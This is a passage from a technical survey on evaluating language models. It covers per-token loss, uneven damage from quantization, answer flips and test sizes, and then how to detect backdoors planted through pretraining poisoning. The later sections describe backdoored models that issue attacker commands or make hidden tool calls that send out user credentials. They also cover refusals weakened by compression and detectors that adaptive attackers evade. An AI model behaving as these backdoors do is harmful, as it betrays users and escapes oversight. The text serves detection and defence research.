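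Common tokens can also move a slice's average loss in the opposite direction from the loss on the words that people care about. In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) gave existing models further training on single subjects, then tested them on new text from the same subject. The loss fell for scientific fields, as expected, but rose for several Wikipedia subjects, such as agriculture. A breakdown by token for a 1-billion-parameter model showed that most of the harm came from a few tokens unrelated to the subject, especially line breaks. After training on particle physics, the model was better at predicting "asymptotic" and "projections" but much worse at predicting line breaks.

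*MiLe Loss* (2023) changed the training objective to give more weight to tokens that are hard to predict. At the stronger settings, perplexity was substantially lower than with ordinary training on rare and moderately common tokens, but a very small increase on the most common tokens made the average higher.

One remedy is to calculate the loss separately for each vocabulary entry, as Magnusson and colleagues do in Paloma. The model's loss on every token is already available, so this only requires grouping the losses by token instead of by document. For the Icelandic model that never saw þ or ð, the entries containing these letters would have noticeably high loss on properly prepared text, while the average loss on the whole Icelandic slice would rise less.

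For some faults it is better to group losses by the preceding token than by the predicted one. A damaged row in the embedding table, like those at ByteDance, can make whatever follows that row's token harder to predict, even if the token itself is as easy to predict as before. With either grouping, a rare token may occur only a few times in the test text, so its average loss will be noisy. The tester can collect more documents that contain it, but must first decide which tokens to look for.

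*When Mean CE Fails* (2026) suggests looking at the whole distribution of token losses, since a few tokens with very high loss can dominate the mean. It also reports the median and other percentiles. A few strange tokens barely affect the median, but this insensitivity also makes it poor at detecting narrow damage, since a model could fail completely on a tenth of the tokens without changing the median much. Comparing two models' losses on each token and looking at the largest increases would be more useful for finding such damage.

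Another approach is to choose in advance which tokens to score. *Olmo 3* introduces masked perplexity, which is calculated only on tokens that are difficult to learn. This removes much of the influence of punctuation and common words. *Olmo 3* applies the measure to UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations.

A token mask based on a healthy model's losses would leave out "chloride" in the sentence about table salt, because that model's loss on the word is low. To find lost knowledge, the mask has to include tokens on which a small model has high loss and a healthy large model has low loss.

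LongPPL applies a similar idea to long documents by scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, find these tokens with a trusted model, which predicts each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. A token counts as a key token if

*ℓ*(short) − *ℓ*(full) > *a*  and  *ℓ*(full) < *b*

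where *ℓ* is the trusted model's loss on the token and *a* and *b* are fixed thresholds. The first condition selects tokens that are much easier to predict with the distant text. The second leaves out tokens that remain hard even then. The perplexity of the model under test is then calculated on the key tokens alone. It had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on long-document benchmarks, where a perfect result would be −1.

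A score of this kind also tracked long-document ability in OlmPool, but LongPPL is less reliable for documents with few key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that documents with fewer than ten key tokens often gave unstable scores, some of them extremely large.

LongPPL also has no advantage where long context doesn't matter. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it to compare styles of written reasoning, all of them short. LongPPL's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62 at two settings, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82.

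The same method could be adapted to other abilities. For medicine, a tester could compare two trusted models, an ordinary one and one trained without medical text, and keep the tokens on which the second is much worse. These tokens would form a slice that depends on medical knowledge, wherever in the data they occur. Long addition doesn't require a second model, because a program can work out which digits depend on a carry and score only those.

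## Testing individual abilities and behaviours with tasks

Loss on a slice measures how well a model predicts existing text. When people use a model, it writes the text itself, and one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and a healthy model gets each step right with a probability of 0.99. It completes the calculation 82% of the time. If a fault lowers the probability to 0.97, the loss on each step rises by only 0.02 nats, but the model succeeds just 54% of the time. A task measures the success rate directly, because the tester gives the model a problem and scores the answer it writes.

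Tasks can also test behaviour, such as whether a model follows instructions or refuses to help with a crime. Ordinary text contains few such exchanges, so a model's loss on it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in them. Developers teach most of this behaviour after pretraining. To check whether a pretraining fault has affected it, they would have to give the suspect model and a reference model the same further training and compare them on these tasks.

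Accuracy scores can also miss changes in behaviour. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. The original models never wrote their reasoning in Greek in 1,000 attempts, even when the question was in Greek. After fine-tuning, the released models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Yet on a Greek test of 1,000 questions, the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5%, close to the original model's 77.2%.

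### Uneven damage in compressed models

The best measurements of uneven damage come from model compression, which makes models cheaper to run. The most common method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Another method, pruning, sets some weights to zero. Both methods slightly damage the model, and the original is still available, so researchers have been able to compare the two for many models.

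Compression is only an analogy for a training fault. Quantization alters nearly every weight of a finished model, usually with no training afterwards, whereas a training fault may begin in a few weights, and later training can repair or spread the damage. Studies of compression can therefore show that damage is sometimes very uneven while an average hardly changes, but they cannot show how often a training fault has this effect.

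This line of research began with image classifiers. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 70% of the weights removed, overall accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.0%, but accuracy in 372 classes changed significantly more or less than the average. The losses were also concentrated in fewer classes than the gains.

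About 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass this significance test by chance. The mildest forms of compression affected 58 and 68 classes, which is weak evidence of uneven damage, but 372 is far too many to be chance. The images whose classifications changed most were already hard, since unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly. In a sample that people checked, 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent damage was on poorly labelled images.

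Language models can similarly degrade more in some languages than in others. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, reduced a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3 bits per weight, using only English text to calibrate the rounding. Perplexity rose 1.35-fold in English, 1.64-fold in French, 3.04-fold in Japanese and 4.37-fold in Arabic. Loss therefore rose by 0.30 nats in English and 1.47 in Arabic. The test used only 32 samples per language, but a Llama model of the same size gave similar results.

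This damage was uneven but not narrow. In English, the Qwen model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 64.7% to 41.8% (guessing gives 25%). Thomas also notes that other researchers found no extra harm to non-English languages in a 70-billion-parameter model under milder compression.

Automatic tests may underestimate the damage. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) quantized a 103-billion-parameter model to 4 bits. Its automatic scores fell by 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French, while its human evaluation scores fell by 16.0% and 16.6%. The human raters chose between pairs of answers to realistic prompts, so the two sets of percentages aren't on the same scale, but the raters evidently noticed problems that barely affected the automatic scores. Performance fell most in mathematics. A 35-billion-parameter model lost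 13.1% of its score on school math problems but only 2.0% on multiple-choice knowledge questions, as one would expect if small errors build up over several steps.

A model's behaviour can get worse while the quality of its writing holds up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 versions of six small models. In nine versions, a standard measure of text quality improved or fell by less than two points, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points. The results depended heavily on the compression method. Under Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points when another language model counted the refusals.

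*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) attributes narrow degradations to the objective of compression, which is to match the original model's outputs closely on average and includes nothing about behaviour. Average pretraining loss has the same limitation. One behavioural test can't replace another either, because refusals, instruction-following and resistance to deceptive prompts declined independently of one another under quantization in *Jagged Robustness* (2026).

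### Answers that change while the score stays the same

Two models with the same accuracy may get different questions right. A flip is a question that one model answers correctly and the other answers wrongly. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but all methods except one 8-bit version produced many flips, often on more than 5% of questions and on as many as 13.6%.

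Gains and losses can nearly cancel because wrong answers change more easily than right ones, which makes up for the fact that a changed wrong answer to a four-option question may still be wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change more easily because models are usually less confident in them. In a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of the correct answers on the knowledge test MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, compression at these rates spoils 30 correct answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If 40% of those 53 become correct, the model gains 21 correct answers. Accuracy then falls by only 0.9 points, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

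Such cancellation is common in published results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, yet a median of 7.2% of the questions had flipped. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

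Exact ties are more likely on a test that small. Most of the comparisons also involve models that hobbyists compressed when the technique was new. In a newer group of professionally compressed models, the median share of flips was 4.8%, compared with 13.7% in the older group. In both groups, the median share of flips was about five times the median change in accuracy.

Flips don't necessarily mean that a model has got worse. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified Llama model twice on 25,282 questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the questions flipped. When the hardware differed, 2.7% flipped. Rounding errors were enough to cause these flips. They also tested two versions of the model that used 8-bit numbers in different places. One had 8.7% flips and no loss of accuracy, while the other had 9.0% flips and lost 0.79 points of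 accuracy.

To tell such cases apart, Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which leaves out every question on which the models agree and checks whether significantly more than half of the flips are losses. The model version that lost accuracy had about 2,280 flips, roughly 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, an excess of losses this large would occur less than once in 50,000 tests.

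It is also worth sorting the flipped questions by subject, since losses in medicine and gains in law can cancel in the total.

### How many questions a test needs

The share of flips also determines how large a test must be. Each question counts as −1 if only the reference model gets it right, +1 if only the suspect model does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy. If *f* is the share of flips and neither model is better, each value has variance *f*, so the average over *n* independent questions has a standard error of √(*f* ÷ *n*).

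At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing this threshold, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, making 2.80 in total. This is the minimum detectable effect:

δ = 2.80 × √(*f* ÷ *n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of questions needed to detect a drop of δ:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *f* ÷ δ²

This is a special case of a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) that applies to any kind of score. To detect a drop of 5 points when 10% of the questions flip, a tester needs 7.85 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05², or about 314 questions. A typical result would be 24 losses and 8 gains.

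*f* is hard to know in advance. In Singh's collection, the median was 4.8% on the science test GPQA, 7.7% on GSM8K and 14% on MMLU, but those figures compare compressed models with their originals, which they closely copy. Separately trained models disagree more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. For two models that get half the questions right, this implies that about 25% of the questions flip, so detecting a 5-point drop takes 785 questions. That 25% may be too high for two runs on the same data, which are probably more alike than two models from different companies.

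| Number of questions | Minimum detectable effect, 10% flips | Minimum detectable effect, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 points | 19.8 points |
| 250 | 5.6 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 14,000 | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, or roughly 250 per subject. If a fault lowers the score in one subject by 20 points, the total falls by only about 0.35 points. That is half the drop that the whole test can reliably detect, even when 10% of answers flip between right and wrong. The average score dilutes narrow damage just as the average loss does. A 20-point drop would be easy to detect in the subject's own score, but a 3-point drop, with 250 questions and the same flip rate, would be statistically significant about one time in three.

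Small tests can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing video frames for a model that answers questions about long videos. Subsets of 200 questions had a minimum detectable effect of 8.3 to 10.4 points. When Lin repeatedly drew 200 of the 900 questions at random, 35.8% of the draws reversed the sign of a small effect measured on all 900.

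The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Its true standard error was about three times what the formula gives, so the test was only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Pooling translations of the same question into several languages causes a similar problem.

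Programs can generate arithmetic problems in almost unlimited numbers. To test carrying digits, a tester could generate 5,000 additions that need a carry and 5,000 that don't. A drop in accuracy on the first set alone would suggest a problem with carrying rather than with numbers in general. Good questions about Icelandic texts are much more expensive because people who know Icelandic usually have to write them.

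Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by removing questions that rarely flip. In ten slightly randomized runs of one model on 12,032 questions, 5,604 never flipped, and removing them kept most of the flips that compression caused. This is sensible for testing compression, which acts much like added noise, but risky for finding missing knowledge, because the removed questions include those that an undamaged model always gets right. If a fault erased the model's knowledge of table salt, its answers to a question about salt could go from always right to always wrong.

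### Testing many abilities at once

A tester who compares 50 subjects and looks only at the worst will often find a drop that seems significant by chance. Kübler and colleagues correct for this with what they call the max drop test:

1. For each task, calculate how far the share of losses among the flips lies above one half, measured in standard errors.
2. Keep the largest of these values.
3. Simulate many comparisons of equally good models by tossing a fair coin for every flip, and record the largest value each time.
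4. Calculate how often a simulated value is at least as large as the real one.

The max drop test works best when only one task is affected, while pooling all the questions works best when the damage is widespread. For one 8-bit version of the Llama model, the pooled test showed nothing unusual (*p* = 0.21), but the max drop test gave *p* = 0.014. Narrow damage would produce this result, but it may be chance, since this was one of 17 model variants tested.

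### Noise in task scores

A model that samples its words at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise and finds that, when a tester compares two models question by question, it is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the tester compares only their overall scores. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

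Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero, where the model always chooses its most likely next word, as a way to avoid sampling many answers per question. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The variance of a question's score is 1/4 with one random answer and approaches 1/12 as more answers are averaged. At zero temperature, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance is still 1/4.

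Training adds noise that more questions and attempts don't remove. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one model three times, changing only the random seed, and the three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If that is right, two single runs would have to differ by about 17 points for the difference to be detected reliably, however many questions the test had. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and the low score may be an occasional failure rather than normal variation. Even so, anyone comparing how two pretrained models behave after fine-tuning should fine-tune each of them several times. All three fine-tuned models reasoned in Greek, so this behaviour was much more stable than accuracy.

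Scores also vary from one pretraining checkpoint to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on the science test ARC-Challenge varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints. Averaging the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints reduces this noise without another training run.

The program that marks the answers can affect a score more than any of these. Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's GSM8K solutions, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. When a score drops unexpectedly, it is worth reading some of the answers before looking for a fault in the model.

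### Scoring the probability of the right answer

Early in training, while accuracy on hard tests is still flat, the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer is a more sensitive measure. When the answer is a single token, using this probability also removes the noise from sampling answers. In Miller's example, this cuts the variance to a third of what it is with one sampled answer per question, as much as tripling the number of questions would.

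Heineman and colleagues compared the usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer across 30 benchmarks. They defined the signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores among 25 models, each trained on different data, divided by the average score. They defined the noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a run, also divided by the average.

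The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns show how often the data that produced the better of two 150-million-parameter models also produced the better of two 1-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same ranking, usual score | Same ranking, bits per byte |
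|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, programming | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH, mathematics | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| SQuAD, reading | 23.8 | 29.0 | 60% | 62% |

The gains are largest in programming and mathematics, where small models solve almost nothing. On PIQA and SQuAD, the rankings improve little or not at all. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the results of a 13-billion-parameter model, bits per byte did worse than the usual score on some tests. The error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy quiz questions. The usual score probably works well on these tests because even small models can answer some of the questions.

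A higher signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee that the measure reflects the ability. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and a model can write a good one while giving a low probability to the version in the answer key. The leaked GSM8K solutions in Marin's training data, described earlier, lowered the model's score only because of a difference in format.

Averaging the loss over a long solution also hides changes on the few tokens that matter. In the 20-step calculation, the fault lowers the success rate from 82% to 54% and adds about 0.4 nats to the total loss on the correct solution. If the solution has 200 tokens, the average rises by only 0.002 nats per token. Because the correct solution contains no mistakes, the loss on it also can't show whether the model would notice and fix its own mistakes.

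Thomas found that likelihood can also recover without the ability recovering. After compressing two models to 3 bits, he added a small correction for each language and trained it on ordinary text. In the Llama model, the corrections removed 69% of the increase in perplexity outside English but restored only 17% of the lost accuracy on knowledge questions. In the Qwen model, the figures were 63% and 28%. Perplexity was measured on web text rather than on the answers to the questions, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on the loss for a language than against scoring the likelihood of the right answer.

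He argues that Llama's accuracy failed to recover because compression damaged its earlier layers more, and errors there spread through the rest of the network. Correcting only the first half of Llama's layers worked better than correcting all of them, but he measured that improvement in perplexity, so the experiment doesn't establish why accuracy failed to recover.

Behaviour often has no single right answer to score, because a model can refuse in countless ways. Kadadekar looked inside the models for a simpler way to detect changes in refusal. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's internal activity, but this direction was almost unchanged in every compressed version tested, including those that had stopped refusing many harmful requests. Measures of the models' uncertainty didn't identify those versions either.

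A tester therefore has to send the requests and judge the replies. The tester needs several replies to each request, because *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites studies in which safety judgments changed with the random seed or the temperature. Repeating each request reduces this noise, and adding different requests shows whether the model refuses more than one kind of harm.

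## Searching for behaviour that appears only after a trigger

A backdoored model behaves like a clean one until its trigger appears in the input. A tester who measures its loss on every language and subject, or asks it ten thousand medical questions, will get normal results unless the text happens to contain the trigger. Larger tests hardly help, because the backdoored and clean models agree on nearly all the added inputs. Testing Icelandic is enough to reveal that a model has lost it, but a tester looking for a backdoor has to hit on the phrase, date or kind of document that triggers it.

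### How few documents can plant a backdoor

The best evidence on how much poisoned text a backdoor takes comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Of these, 36 were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 scattered poisoned documents, which were meant to teach the model to write random tokens after a trigger phrase. Every combination was trained with three seeds.

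They then had each model continue ordinary text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

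The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, out of 260 billion for the largest models. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so suppose that the loss on each one is 10 nats higher than on ordinary text. The average training loss then rises by

10 × 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.000016 nats

This is less than 1/150 of the noise floor of 0.0027.

A behaviour subtler than gibberish may take more documents to plant. The researchers planted a second backdoor, which made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it. One poisoned version of the model scored within a point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. The researchers' version of post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, removed the pretraining backdoors.

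In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the pretraining of a model with about a billion parameters while running ten experiments on it at once, so they had a clean model to compare with during training. The experiments changed 1.8% of the training tokens. One of them planted a backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt. The backdoor worked, but the ten experiments together had very little effect on the course of training or on general performance.

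A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor can survive post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a command that lets an attacker run programs on the user's machine. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or a type of ordinary-looking file path.

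With the file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. Without a trigger, the models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

For the file path, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. But even the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, was small, and the planted action was a single fixed command. The poisoning was also heavy, at about 500,000 documents. In one run with only 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts. Filtering would therefore have to be very thorough, since a filter that caught 99% of the 500,000 documents would leave 5,000.

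A developer who finds a suspicious batch of data might train a small model on it to check its effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this test can give false reassurance. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

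Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can link German to either one, and it mostly links it to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so with them added, only the name predicts German. Adding clean examples increased harmful behaviour less. In a test with examples of a model cheating on its tasks, it raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only under the system prompt that accompanied the cheating.

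Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and did not test pretraining. The amount of clean text made little difference in the 250-document experiments, so dilution may matter less in pretraining.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* requests, drawn independently from the same source, and it misbehaves on none of them. If it misbehaves on a share *p* of all such requests, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

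(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 clean replies, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still have up to a million failures a day.

The 3/*n* limit holds only for requests like those in the sample. If one request in a billion contains the trigger, the tester needs about three billion requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If only the attacker knows the trigger, it never occurs in ordinary requests. The model may then fail on 100% of the attacker's requests but 0% of ordinary ones, and the limit applies only to the ordinary ones.

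Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from a clean sample by estimating how likely each request was to produce a failure. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can mean sampling many answers or calculating the probability of one particular bad answer.
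2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of records such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that these points should lie near a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest *p* among a much larger number of requests.

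Suppose that the riskiest 1% of requests have a *p* of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have a *p* of at least one in ten thousand. −ln *p* then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line continues, −ln *p* falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would have a *p* of about e^−4.1, or 1.7%. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 requests without seeing any failures.

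Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores were too low 72% of the time.

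The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. A deliberate trigger also breaks the pattern that the line depends on. Requests without the trigger get the same scores as they would from a clean model, so those scores can't reveal a phrase that raises *p* from almost 0 to almost 1. The forecast might still detect a loosely made backdoor if common words that resemble the trigger raise *p* slightly.

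### Testing phrases and comparing pairs of inputs

A tester who suspects particular triggers, such as a date, a company name or an odd string that recurs in the training data, can try them, but cannot try every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases. Testing them all at a million per second would take four years, and testing all four-token phrases would take about 200,000 years.

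A guess at the trigger doesn't always have to be exact. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in small Gemma models. Other models needed more of the phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that completely different words can sometimes work too. But a tester can't rely on inexact guesses. The Pythia model that switched to German sometimes responded to similar phrases just after the poisoning, but rarely did after some further training on clean text.

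The cleanest way to test a suspected trigger is to send the same request with and without it, then compare the model's actions as well as its text. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose trigger is a system date of 2026. The agent gives the user the same reply with or without the trigger, but when the trigger is present, it also makes a hidden tool call that sends the user's credentials to an attacker.

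Some methods vary the input without targeting a particular phrase. STRIP, for example, makes many altered copies of an input and checks whether the model's output stays unusually predictable, as it may if a trigger survives the changes. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested STRIP on backdoors triggered by the length of the input rather than its words. STRIP worked only when the altered copies were long enough to trigger the backdoor.

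A tester can also compare the suspect model with a second, clean model. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this while the model is in use, through a common method for speeding up large models. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger changes the large model's behaviour, it rejects many more of the drafted tokens. In the main experiments, the check missed at most 0.3% of requests with a trigger. False alarms came mostly from short replies. The check can fail if the small model has the same backdoor, which is a real possibility if both models were trained on the same web pages.

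### Reconstructing the trigger

Reconstruction methods try to recover an unknown trigger. One approach searches for inputs that make a suspicious output more likely, but it has performed poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a competition in which such methods had a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models, comparable to a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

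Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its training data:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and lets it write. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs.
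3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The model draws little information from the piece when it processes the question, its output becomes very predictable, and that output differs from its normal answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

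The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the equation behind the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 21% on the false-alarm rate. For the insecure code, the last step used a program that looks for security flaws, so the tester had to know what kind of harm to check for.

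Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other scanners on some of the models with the fixed-sentence backdoor. BAIT looks for a planted output instead of a trigger, and ICLScan has to be given the planted behaviour in advance.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
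| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The new method's developers ran this comparison and are not neutral, and the two older methods did worse in it than in their original papers. BAIT also failed to flag the length-triggered models in *MetaBackdoor*.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised a fixed trigger. It was tested only on models that had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning. A model may be much less likely to reproduce 250 documents scattered among billions of pretraining tokens.

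Triggers that consist of a topic or situation are harder to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered the backdoor. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares activity inside models, found a prompt about Harry Potter that was not obsessive enough to set off the backdoor but would still give a tester a useful lead.

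Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the tester already knows the harmful action and wants to find the situation that causes it. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of a trusted one. If Δ*W* is the difference between the two versions of a weight matrix and *x*ₖ is the vector that normally enters that matrix for token *k*, then

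σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖

measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to that token. The raw values are misleading because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others even in clean models. When Khilar ranked all tokens for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore converts each value to a standard score,

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) ÷ *s*(*k*)

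where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(*k*) in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. The token with the highest score in any of the early layers is the prime suspect, after the method has discarded punctuation and very short fragments.

For one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two kinds of small model. An early version of the detection score raised false alarms on two of six clean models. It raised none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of each model's weight changes. However, six models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

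The method fails against an attacker who knows how it works. Khilar trained models to keep the trigger's score low, and the method then missed both backdoors in this test, even though the backdoors worked as well as before. None of the models had much more than half a billion parameters, and related methods have done worse on larger models. Khilar cites one that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

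For a pretraining run, a more basic difficulty is finding a trusted model to subtract. An earlier checkpoint may already contain the backdoor, and subtracting a much earlier one leaves almost everything the model has learned since.

### Signals inside the model

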